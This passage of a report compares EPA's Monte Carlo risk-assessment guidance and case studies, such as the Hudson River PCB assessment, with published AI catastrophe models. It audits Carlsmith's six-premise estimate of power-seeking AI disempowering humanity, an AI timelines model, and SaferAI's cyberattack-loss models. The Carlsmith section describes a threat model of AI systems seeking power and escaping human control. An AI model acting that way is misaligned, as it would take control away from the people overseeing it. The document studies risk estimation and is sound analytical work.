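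Other commenters thought the policy too weak. One calculated that 0.1% of children aged six and under was about 23,000 children. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, argued that any policy protecting less than 100% of the population is flawed. EPA replied that the most exposed 0.1% were not necessarily unprotected, because the safe dose has a large margin built in. Commenters also objected that children may eat several related pesticides on the same day, while under the policy EPA tests each one separately. EPA called the policy a first step and had not yet chosen a percentile for combined exposures.

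## How often EPA has used probabilistic assessment since 1997

EPA's pesticide office routinely runs probabilistic assessments. It is much harder to tell how common they are at Superfund sites, for which the agency wrote its most detailed guidance. In its 2014 white paper, EPA describes its practice through examples, which can't show what share of Superfund risk assessments or cleanup decisions relied on Monte Carlo analysis.

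According to the white paper, EPA's usual methods in 2014 still combined point values, and the use of probabilistic methods varied greatly among programs, offices and regions. Staff had applied them mainly to exposure and very little to toxicity data. The white paper also cites a 2007 survey by Lester and colleagues, who found more than twenty applications since 2000, some of them EPA's. That is about three a year, though such a survey probably misses assessments that stayed in site files. Olsen (2000), in *Variability and Uncertainty in Risk Estimation for Brownfields Redevelopment*, called point estimates the standard practice for former industrial land and said that probabilistic methods were becoming more common.

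EPA's eight 1997 conditions apply only to probabilistic assessments, so an ordinary EPA assessment never had to meet them. They are therefore a stricter benchmark for an AI catastrophe model than EPA's everyday practice.

### The sixteen case studies

The white paper's case studies are the best evidence of how EPA has used these methods. The table groups them by the program mainly responsible for each.

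| Program | Studies | Subjects | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 5 | Residues in food, combined exposure to related pesticides, deaths of birds, arsenic from treated wood (two studies) | Monte Carlo analysis in one and two dimensions, sensitivity analysis |
| Research office | 4 | Air pollution reaching watersheds, the condition of rivers and estuaries, particles in Philadelphia's air, stream ecology | Rough point estimates, random sampling, microexposure analysis, a Bayesian network |
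| Air | 3 | Ozone, fine particles and mortality (two studies) | Two-dimensional analysis, expert elicitation |
| Superfund | 2 | PCBs in the Hudson River | One-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis |
| Water | 1 | *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite, in drinking water | Two-dimensional and Bayesian analysis |
| Policy | 1 | Sea-level rise | Expert elicitation |

Sixteen is a generous count. The two studies of treated wood belong to one project, as do the two on fine particles and the two on the Hudson, which leaves thirteen projects. Two of those, the watershed estimate and the survey of rivers and estuaries, don't use any distributions in a risk calculation. The white paper can include them because it defines probabilistic risk analysis very broadly. Superfund has its own three-tier process, but the white paper includes only one Superfund site.

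The examples were also getting old. All sixteen appear in EPA's 2009 draft, *Using Probabilistic Methods to Enhance the Role of Risk Analysis in Decision-Making*. The agency added no newer cases during five years of public comment, peer review and revision.

Some of the studies follow the guidance closely. Before simulating children's exposure to arsenic from playsets and decks, staff did the preliminary sensitivity analysis that Principle 1 calls for, moving each input from its median to its 25th or 75th percentile to see which ones mattered. They identified six, including how often children wash their hands, and concluded that they needed better data on how much residue rubs off onto a child's hand. The water office went further than the 1997 policy, which did not cover human dose-response. Its *Cryptosporidium* analysis included the relation between dose and infection in people and helped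 support the economic case for a drinking water rule.

### PCBs in the Hudson River

PCBs are a group of 209 industrial chemicals that EPA classifies as probable human carcinogens. General Electric's capacitor plants released them into the upper Hudson for decades, and they built up in the fish. Two consulting firms, TAMS Consultants and Gradient Corporation, prepared EPA's assessment of the risk, the *Revised Human Health Risk Assessment* (2000), for the agency's regional office in New York. EPA released the first version in August 1999 and revised it in response to comments from a panel of independent reviewers.

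The regional office already had a point estimate showing that fish were the main source of exposure and that the risk was too high. It added a Monte Carlo analysis because the site was large and complicated and the public was very interested in it. EPA's *Executive Summary Human Health Risk Assessment* (1999) describes the inputs for people who eat their catch:

| Input | Average and high point estimates | Basis of the distribution |
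|---|---|---|
| Fish eaten | About 6 and 51 half-pound meals a year | A 1991 survey of New York anglers, with surveys from other states as a check |
| Years of fishing | 12 and 40 (for cancer) | The same survey, and census data on how often people move |
| PCBs lost in cooking | 20% and none | Published studies |
| Body weight | EPA's standard values | National health surveys |
| Species eaten | An average over species | The angler survey |

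The concentrations of PCBs in fish came from a model that forecast their decline, and the toxicity values were EPA's usual ones.

Superfund assessors normally assume that exposure lasts as long as a person lives in the area, but an angler can move and keep fishing the same river, or stop fishing without moving. The regional office therefore estimated years of fishing separately, by combining the angler survey with migration data for the five surrounding counties. The median and 95th percentile were both higher than the standard values. The office based its point estimates of 12 and 40 years on those two percentiles, so the probabilistic work also changed the conventional calculation.

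The assessors wanted a two-dimensional analysis, but they had too little information to describe the uncertainty in several inputs, including years of fishing. They ran a one-dimensional simulation of 10,000 anglers for each of 72 combinations of input distributions, a total of 720,000 simulated anglers. The results for cancer, per 10,000 people, were as follows:

| Percentile of anglers | Low estimate | Base case | High estimate |
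|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 90th | 0.7 | 5 | 20 |
| 95th | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| 99th | 3 | 40 | 100 |

The point estimates were 0.3 in 10,000 for an average angler and 10 in 10,000 for the reasonable maximum exposure (RME). The RME estimate is very close to the base case's 95th percentile, which EPA recommends as the starting point for decisions. It combines the 90th percentile of fish consumption with a high number of years and no loss in cooking, but it averages over species, so the high values do not push it into the extreme tail.

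According to Olsen and DeBofsky (2025), in *Human Health and Ecological Risks*, this match gave EPA's reviewers additional confidence in the point estimates behind the remedy. That confidence should be limited, because the two calculations are not independent. They share the angler survey, the forecast of PCB levels and the toxicity values, and EPA took the exposure factors for the point estimate from the base case. The match shows that the point estimate describes a highly exposed angler, as it should, but not that the survey or the forecast is right. The 95th percentile also varies thirtyfold across the 72 combinations.

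The comparison for illnesses other than cancer also has a smaller problem. Olsen and DeBofsky report that the high estimate for a young child, 104 times the reference dose, lies between the simulation's 95th and 99th percentiles. But the simulated anglers of 1999 were at least ten years old when they started. If the revised simulation kept that rule, the high estimate for an adult, 65 times the reference dose, is a fairer match, and it falls between the 90th percentile (31) and the 95th (82).

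### Whether the simulation changed the remedy

In February 2002 EPA decided to dredge the river. EPA's *Record of Decision (ROD) & Responsiveness Summary* calls for removing about 2.65 million cubic yards of contaminated sediment from a 40-mile stretch. The long-term goal is 0.05 mg of PCBs per kg of fish, low enough for an adult to eat 51 half-pound meals a year. The interim targets are 0.2 mg/kg for someone who eats one meal a month and 0.4 mg/kg for someone who eats one every two months. At all three levels, a person would take in between 0.54 and 0.58 mg of PCBs a year, so the levels differ almost entirely because they are based on different amounts of fish eaten.

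These goals are based on the point estimates. The figure of 51 meals is the 90th percentile of the angler survey, which EPA could find without a simulation.

The simulation could hardly have overturned the decision anyway. The cancer result depended somewhat on the assumptions, since the low estimate puts the 95th percentile exactly at the usual upper limit of one in 10,000. The result for other illnesses did not, because the median angler took in twice the reference dose even on the low estimate, and eleven times the reference dose in the base case.

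Under RAGS 3A, a probabilistic assessment is not useful if the decision would be the same without it. The Hudson analysis looks unnecessary by that test, but the region could not be sure of the result beforehand and had to defend an expensive remedy in public. EPA says that involving the community early and presenting the results carefully made people more willing to accept them, though that is the agency's own judgment. The two favorable accounts are also not fully independent, because Marian Olsen, who led the work on the white paper's case studies, co-wrote the 2025 review.

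### The help that EPA promised

In its 1997 policy, EPA announced case studies, training and technical guidance for its assessors. It began with the technical guidance, starting work on the framework for input distributions that led to the 1998 workshop. The pesticide office issued its own guidance in 1998, and the Superfund program issued RAGS 3A in 2001.

The case studies took much longer. The final collection appeared in July 2014, seventeen years after the policy. Some program offices held training sessions on Monte Carlo software, but in 2014 the white paper still recommended introductory and advanced courses for every office and a central store of case studies.

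RAGS 3A also announced a companion workbook, Part B. EPA's 2014 list of its guidance on probabilistic methods includes the 2001 volume but not the workbook. The list may be incomplete, but omitting a book of worked examples would be odd.

### Explanations for the uneven use

The white paper's technical panel talked to managers and assessors and compiled a list of obstacles to probabilistic assessment. The two that come up most often are that it generally takes substantially more time and effort, and that it needs specialists who are in short supply. Point estimates, by contrast, have settled default values, established procedures and an audience that already understands them.

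Some managers also see little use for a range when they have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether exposure exceeds the reference dose. EPA replies that a distribution can show where the answer would change, which for the lake was at 7.6 grams of fish a day. But it concedes that, as an institution, it lacked a clear understanding of how to use probabilistic results in decisions, although some of its offices were already doing so. It also acknowledges that describing uncertainty more fully sometimes makes the choice less clear.

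The panel also reports that outsiders may think a regulator is stalling when analysts run many scenarios through several models. Delay was also a main concern of the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group that favors strong regulation. Shudtz (2009), in *New EPA White Paper on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, praised the draft's explanation of the methods but complained that none of its case studies gave figures for the resources used. Collecting and checking the data to replace a default value takes time and money, and he worried that this work would delay decisions needed to protect people.

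He had a point about the missing figures. Readers can't weigh the benefits of the Hudson simulation against its cost without knowing what it cost. The final white paper says extra spending may pay for itself through better decisions, but its section on resources gives no amounts.

Shudtz also questioned who supplies the data. Before 1998 the pesticide office used worst-case assumptions, including residues at the legal maximum, which it later kept for rough screening. The newer method can use surveys of food in shops, some run by the manufacturers. He asked whether it might be better to keep assuming the legal maximum, avoid a dispute over the data's reliability and move on to the next decision. In his view, choosing between a default and a distribution is as much a matter of policy as of science.

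This reflects a suspicion that polluters gain from realistic distributions, because these remove the safety margin in the defaults. The evidence is mixed. In most cases the pesticide office had reviewed, exposure at the 99.9th percentile was well below the old estimate, and the simulation in the New Jersey chloroform case also gave a much lower figure than the point estimate. On the Hudson, the two methods nearly agreed. Shudtz himself read the sixteen case studies as showing that probabilistic methods sometimes lead to stricter rules, sometimes to looser ones and sometimes to no change. The suspicion seems best founded where the old estimate combines maximum values, and weaker at Superfund sites, where the RME already mixes high and average values.

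Supporters answer that a default also has a drawback, because nobody knows how much protection it provides. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, has asked for a clear account of uncertainty in risk assessments since 1983. In 2002 it found EPA's estimates of health benefits not fully credible because the agency had not dealt formally with uncertainty. EPA's Science Advisory Board argued in 2007 that if the agency used these methods more, researchers would have a reason to collect the data the methods need. On this view, EPA should not wait for adequate data before using distributions.

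No one has measured how much each obstacle matters, but comparing the two programs suggests that set-up work and unclear decision rules have limited probabilistic assessment more than any objection to probability itself. The pesticide office adopted one piece of software for dietary exposure, which uses national surveys of food and residues and produces results for the whole US population and 26 subgroups. The office could reuse it for each new pesticide, whereas much of a Superfund assessor's work is particular to one site. The pesticide office had also fixed a percentile in advance, so its managers knew how to use the result, while a Superfund manager has to choose a percentile and defend it. Shudtz, a critic, similarly wanted standard procedures for which tools assessors should use and when.

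### The guidance in 2026

EPA's page for *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund Volume III* was still online in June 2026, and its page for *Probabilistic Risk Assessment White Paper and Supporting Documents* was online in March 2026. This doesn't show that staff still use the documents, but Olsen and DeBofsky cited the agency's 1997 guidance in January 2025 when they explained the Hudson simulation.

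On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science". It directs federal agencies to document uncertainties, including how they pass through a model, and discourages reliance on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions. The order does not mention EPA's Monte Carlo policy, but an assessor could cite it to support using a distribution, which shows how unlikely a given assumption is, and a company could cite it to oppose a high-end default.

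In July 2025 EPA announced that it was eliminating its Office of Research and Development, which had worked on seven of the sixteen case studies and supplied two of the three co-chairs of the panel that wrote the white paper. A lack of trained staff was already one of the main obstacles to probabilistic assessment in 2014. The agency may now have fewer people who know how to carry out these assessments, even though it may have more reason to do them.

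## Checking published AI catastrophe models against the conditions

No regulator requires AI catastrophe models to meet EPA's eight conditions, and the people who built the models below had other purposes. But EPA wrote that the spirit of its 1997 policy applies equally to methods other than Monte Carlo analysis, so the conditions can at least serve as a checklist. Only one of the three models gives a probability of catastrophe. Another forecasts when AI systems will reach certain abilities, and the third forecasts how much money people will lose to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

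### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the possibility that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, considered systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, persuasion or military strategy. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

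The table also gives medians from 21 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, who answered the same questions in 2023.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Main basis of Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become feasible and affordable | 65% | 80% | His own forecast, Open Philanthropy studies and expert opinion |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Planning should help with many tasks |
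| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | Developers can't directly control a system's goals, but testing should catch many problems |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Some developers will be careless, and countries may not cooperate |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% | Things already look dire by then, but people may still regain control |
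| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | A brief judgment that he had not thought about much |

An existential catastrophe here is roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The overall probability is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He did not revise the six figures in the report to match, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

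When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The inputs don't have to be extreme to produce this range, because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together. Six premises at 86% each give 40%, and six at 46% each give 1%. He also says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. He does not list the low and high values, so nobody can repeat the test or see which premise affected the total most.

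Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, so the figures can be multiplied without assuming that the premises are independent. Multiplying them does assume that people can imagine the earlier premises being true and adjust their answers accordingly, which Carlsmith acknowledges is difficult. If someone gave the same six figures without adjusting them, the Fréchet bounds described earlier would allow a joint probability anywhere from zero to 40%.

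Carlsmith may also count the same consideration twice. He doubts premise 3 partly because regulation, liability and public anger would discourage companies from using systems they weren't sure about. He doubts premise 4 partly because market pressure and regulation would push companies to prevent such expensive failures. But premise 4 assumes premise 3 is true, so it covers only scenarios where unsafe systems look attractive despite the incentives for caution. Those incentives might still work later, but a reader can't tell how much of the 35% doubt about premise 4 was already counted under premise 3.

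To check the effect of the wording, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, which also rounds to 5%. Logically, it should be at least as high as the original 5.1%, because the shorter argument drops the requirement of strong incentives and so covers more scenarios, but the gap is trivial compared with the range from 1% to 40%. He doubted that restating the argument removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

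Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He published them because he thought they would communicate his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreements more productive.

### What reviewers did with the same premises

Open Philanthropy also asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the draft. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects their comments. The philosopher David Thorstad's answers imply a probability of 0.00002%, mainly because he put premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%. Another reviewer's overall estimate was above 77%, almost four million times as high.

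Some forecasters did not fully trust their own results. Ben Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted a couple of percent. He thought the large number of steps might have biased the figure downward. One possible reason is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps are sure to happen but a cautious forecaster gives each one 99%, the product is about 90%.

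The superforecasters' result also depends on how their answers are combined. Their median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall probabilities was 1%. Both figures can be correct, because the median forecaster may be a different person for each premise. Anyone who summarizes a panel one input at a time should therefore also report each person's results, as a reviewer of EPA's pilot study on air pollution suggested.

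The figures also give a rough sensitivity analysis. Replacing Carlsmith's estimates for the first three premises with the superforecasters' medians doubles the estimated risk, while doing the same for the last three divides it by about fifty. Premise 5 alone accounts for a factor of eight. The superforecasters therefore disagree with Carlsmith mostly about whether people could contain a serious failure, and much less about whether anyone will build such systems.

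In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6% chance that AGI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. The longer period explains some of the difference from 1%, but the wording may matter too. Carlsmith said he had not moved far toward the superforecasters' view, partly because their record on long-term questions is less proven.

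All of these figures depend on his division of the problem into six premises. Another reviewer objected that this division lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when it could just as well list what has to go right to avoid one. If lasting safety requires three things, each 80% likely given the ones before, the probability of safety is only 51%. Varying the probabilities of the six premises will not reveal this kind of model uncertainty.

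### Distributions over probabilities

Carlsmith briefly tried sampling from ranges for the premises, which narrowed the spread somewhat but missed some correlations. Bates developed the idea further in *Dissolving AI Risk*, arguing that intuition misleads people who multiply several uncertain probabilities, because a single low value makes the whole product low. If each of the six premises has a 10% chance of being almost certainly false, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them is, in which case the risk is close to zero.

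The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't by itself lower the probability of catastrophe. If the inputs are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero should treat a catastrophe as 5% likely. The median of the products may be much lower than their mean, but the mean is the right figure for a single yes-or-no event. The spread is useful mainly for showing how far new evidence could move the estimate.

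### Forecasts of AI milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI systems will fully automate coding and when they will reach superintelligence, defined as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither milestone is a harm, so the model is better judged as a possible input to a risk assessment than as a risk assessment itself. An assessor could use the dates to help estimate the first of Carlsmith's premises but would still need estimates for the other five.

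The model meets part of condition 1 because it names its endpoints, though "virtually all cognitive tasks" is open to interpretation. On condition 2, the group lets readers try out the model. The code for its older simulations, made for a scenario called AI 2027, is also public. uvafan's *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* says users can enter their own parameters in a file and rerun the forecast. This makes the results easier to reproduce but doesn't show where the parameters came from.

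The December 2025 version puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the change to expecting a smaller speedup in AI research before that milestone. The revision moved the estimate substantially, as happened between EPA's two elicitations on air pollution.

A simplified example shows why the form of such a model matters. One method in the older simulations extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Suppose a system can do one-hour tasks today, and this length doubles in the next six months. The table compares two ways the trend might continue.

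| Task length needed for the milestone | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000,000 hours | 10.0 years | 4.4 years |

Making the milestone a thousand times harder delays it by five years on the steady curve, but by only about one year on the accelerating curve, because that curve reaches infinity after five years. An assessor who varied only the milestone's difficulty would find it very important in the first model and fairly unimportant in the second.

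In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous writer, published a critique of the AI 2027 timeline models. In the discussion that followed, commenters disagreed about whether performance on tidy programming tasks, which a computer can score, is a good guide to performance on ordinary software work. One commenter who defended the forecast replied that it adjusted for this difference, though perhaps not enough. Commenters also argued about how much of the draft its reviewers had read.

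In a separate exchange, one of the modellers argued that any forecast covering all the important factors needs intuitive estimates for several parameters. He still thought such models were worth publishing, because their reasoning is more transparent than a vague justification. The critic didn't object to publishing them. EPA's Principle 6 allows judgments that the analyst clearly labels, so it is compatible with the modeller's position. But labelling judgments doesn't make them reliable, and an elaborate simulation can make it harder to see how much the result depends on them.

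### Expected losses from cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, came closest to the type of analysis EPA had in mind. The lead authors worked at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. Each model estimates the expected financial loss per year:

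Expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In an example with invented figures, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, so the expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 150 and the success rate to 10%, the expected annual loss triples to $60 million.

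An attacker has to complete a series of steps to succeed, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Murray and colleagues multiply the probabilities of these steps, each given that the previous one succeeded. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones affect the probabilities of others. Scores on two tests of AI hacking ability are at the top of the diagram, and a Monte Carlo simulation works down from them to the loss.

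The estimates for attacks without AI draw on security companies, government agencies, news reports and past cases. These data are patchy because attackers reveal little and victims often keep quiet. One expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to make fifty sets of estimates, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI ability, then discuss them with the others and revise them.

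For the other eight models, the team gave a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five prompts that each described a different imaginary expert. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. EPA's definition of an expert requires training and experience, which a prompt can only describe. The five sets of answers also came from the same language model, so they are less independent than answers from five people would be, and they varied less than the human experts' answers did.

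In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the estimated loss would be too low by a factor of 37. Murray and colleagues report that the increases in total risk based on human estimates could be more than ten times as large as those based on simulated ones, and that the simulated experts' results may be systematically too low.

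In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. In its answers, the language model had suggested that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but the shapes of the distributions also contributed. For quantities, the team used a PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b and this mean:

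Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the damage per attack without AI is most likely $50,000 but could range from $10,000 to $1 million. The mean is about $202,000. If a simulated expert then gives a most likely value of $60,000 for attacks with AI, with a range from $30,000 to $150,000, the mean falls to $70,000. The most likely damage rises by a fifth, but the expected damage drops by about two-thirds because the new range excludes damage above $150,000. Murray and colleagues identify this narrowing as one cause of the two decreases, so neither decrease is good evidence that AI makes the attacks less harmful.

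The sensitivity analysis divided the increase in risk among the four factors in proportion to the logarithm of each one's change. In the invented example, the doubled success rate accounts for 63% of the increase and the extra groups for 37%. No factor dominated across all nine models. All four contributed about equally to the uncertainty under a second measure, which is how much the distribution of losses changes once one factor is known.

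To save work, the team did not ask about steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. AI could raise the success rate of any one of these steps by a factor of at most 1.18, so skipping a single step is sensible. But four such steps in one attack could together almost double the chance of success, much as the minor inputs at the lake added up.

The simulation handles one kind of dependence well. Each run takes all its inputs from the same expert, so if an expert expects large effects on every factor, those answers stay together. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. Half the runs then show a sixteenfold increase, and the average increase is 8.5-fold. If the simulation mixed the two experts' answers at random, only one run in sixteen would show the full increase, and the average would be about 5.1-fold.

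Murray and colleagues' model deals less well with extreme losses, because its output describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean about that much every year, or a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion. Murray and colleagues say that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, and that modeling the tail separately would probably be more accurate than relying on experts to allow for it in their averages. They also note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount. That probability would be more useful for assessing catastrophic risk.

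The team assumes in its models that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities and that defenders do not improve. It calls the results illustrative and advises against using the numbers directly for decisions without further validation. It thinks the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first, and can help experts find exactly where they disagree.

### The audit

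The table applies the eight conditions to the two models that estimate harm. The marks for the cyberattack models are based on the main text of the 2025 report.

| Condition | Carlsmith | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and scope | Partly met: he sets a date and defines his terms, but considers the premises too imprecise for a proper forecast | Met: they estimate annual losses in dollars for nine defined types of attack |
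| 2. Methods | Partly met: he explains each figure, but not the forecasts behind premise 1 or the increase to over 10% | Partly met: they explain the method in detail, but had yet to release the code and prompts |
| 3. Sensitivity | Partly met: he gives a range from 1% to 40%, but does not rank the premises | Met: they compare the four factors in two ways |
| 4. Dependence | Partly met: each premise assumes the earlier ones, but his sampling missed some correlations | Partly met: they keep each expert's answers together, but leave out the effects of partly successful steps |
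| 5. Distributions | Not met: he gives single probabilities and does not publish the ranges he sampled | Partly met: they justify the types of curve, but eight models rely on simulated experts |
| 6. Numerical stability | Not applicable: the main result is a simple multiplication | Not met: they report no test of whether the tail had settled |
| 7. Point estimates | Met: the main result is a point estimate | Not met: they give no separate calculation from single values |
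| 8. Toxicity values, by analogy | Partly met: the premises build on one another, but incentives for caution may count twice | Met: they fix some steps at 100% so that the same skill does not count twice |

Some of these marks are debatable. A probability for a yes-or-no event is a complete distribution over its two outcomes, so condition 5 arguably doesn't apply to Carlsmith. The table marks it as unmet because he also sampled from ranges and used a wide spread to describe his uncertainty. On condition 7, Murray and colleagues explain that multiplying experts' most likely values is statistically unsound. That is a good reason not to rely on the calculation, but they could still have included it.

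The marks are also weak evidence of which estimate is closer to the truth. The cyberattack models do better on condition 3 because they have more inputs to analyse and a simulation to analyse them with. They fail condition 6, which can't be applied to an estimate made by multiplying six numbers because there is no simulation to test.

### Which gaps better reporting could close

Several of the failures would be easy to fix. Carlsmith could list the low and high values he tried and give a new probability for each premise to match his increase to more than 10%. Murray and colleagues could state how many runs they used, repeat the simulation with new random numbers, and report the result from single-value inputs. They could also test how much the losses change if the steps of an attack are more closely related than they assumed. These changes would make the models easier to check but would not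 supply better evidence for the inputs.

Condition 5 is harder for Carlsmith to meet. He could publish a distribution for every premise, but he would have no measurements to justify the shapes of those distributions. His estimate would still fall outside EPA's policy on the more natural reading of "adequate supporting data", however well he documented it. On the looser reading, he could argue that an estimate meant to focus a debate needs very little data.

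The cyberattack models are a borderline case. They use some data on attacks without AI, but rely on judgment for the effect of AI, which they were built to estimate. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data link a score on their tests to a change in real attacks. This link resembles a dose-response relation, with AI ability as the dose and extra damage as the response. EPA left human dose-response out of its 1997 policy, even though toxicologists usually had at least some data from animal experiments.

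Researchers could fill part of this gap with controlled studies that compare attackers with and without AI. But these studies are expensive, could not realistically include state spies, and can test only existing AI systems. The team chose its method partly because it wanted estimates for more capable systems. It also says that completely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach, which limits how far anyone could extend these models to an unprecedented catastrophe.

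Losses from cyberattacks at least recur every year, so researchers can compare the estimates with whatever attackers and victims reveal. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers should live to see whether his claims come true. But a single outcome will do little to settle the disagreement over probabilities, because a catastrophe by 2070 is unlikely under both his original 5% estimate and the superforecasters' 1%.

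## Preparing an AI catastrophe assessment to the same standard

An assessor who wanted to bring an AI catastrophe estimate as close as possible to EPA's standard could follow these steps:

1. Define the harm, the date and what people do about the risk in the meantime.
2. Name the decision and work out which probabilities would change it.
3. Write down rival models of how the harm could come about.
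4. Separate the inputs that have data from those that depend on judgment alone.
5. Elicit the judgments.
6. Test how much the result depends on relations between the inputs.
7. Report the results, including what the analysis leaves out.
8. Apply a decision rule that the decision maker chose in advance.

EPA requires a workplan before a probabilistic assessment at a Superfund site. A workplan would be even more useful for an AI catastrophe assessment, because there are so few data to check the result against. Without one, an assessor could adjust the definition of catastrophe, the model or the decision rule until the answer looked right.

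### The harm, the date and the baseline

Published estimates of AI risk differ partly because people were answering different questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* surveys people who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The survey figures used here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the outcome of bringing together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025.

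| Source | Harm | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | Median 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
| The same panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
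| Forecasting Research Institute, 22 participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% in the concerned group, 0.12% in the skeptical group |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, for each of 24 risks | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the risks |

AI Impacts gave no date, so one respondent may have had the next thirty years in mind and another the next thousand. The death of 10% of the population is a better endpoint for an assessment because someone could count the deaths, though people might still argue about whether AI caused them.

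The assessor also has to describe the experts' answers in terms of the question they were asked. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first gave this as the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The difference is large, because a panelist who expects 23% of the panel to choose a scenario may think it very unlikely that a majority will.

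The baseline is harder to define, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's (2024) essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI doesn't exist without human activity, and companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want that. The assessor therefore has to write down which laws and safety measures the estimate assumes. The Delphi study did this in outline by asking about two futures. It put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for 18 risks under business as usual and for five under "pragmatic mitigations".

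### Which probabilities would change the decision

EPA tells assessors to ask at the outset, "Will a quantitative estimate of uncertainty improve the decision?" For a measure that reduces the risk of a single catastrophe, a simple formula helps to answer this:

Break-even probability = cost of the measure / (share of the risk removed × harm)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government is considering two measures to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, about 10% of the world's population. Outside testing of new AI systems would cost $40 billion and remove a tenth of the risk, while a long delay in AI development would cost $16 trillion and remove half. If the government values each life at $1 million, a deliberately low figure, testing is worthwhile when the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.05%, and the delay is worthwhile when it is above 4%.

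Every estimate in the table above is higher than 0.05%, so a better estimate would probably not change the decision about testing. It could change the decision about the delay, because the panel's estimates of 1% and 5% fall on opposite sides of the 4% threshold.

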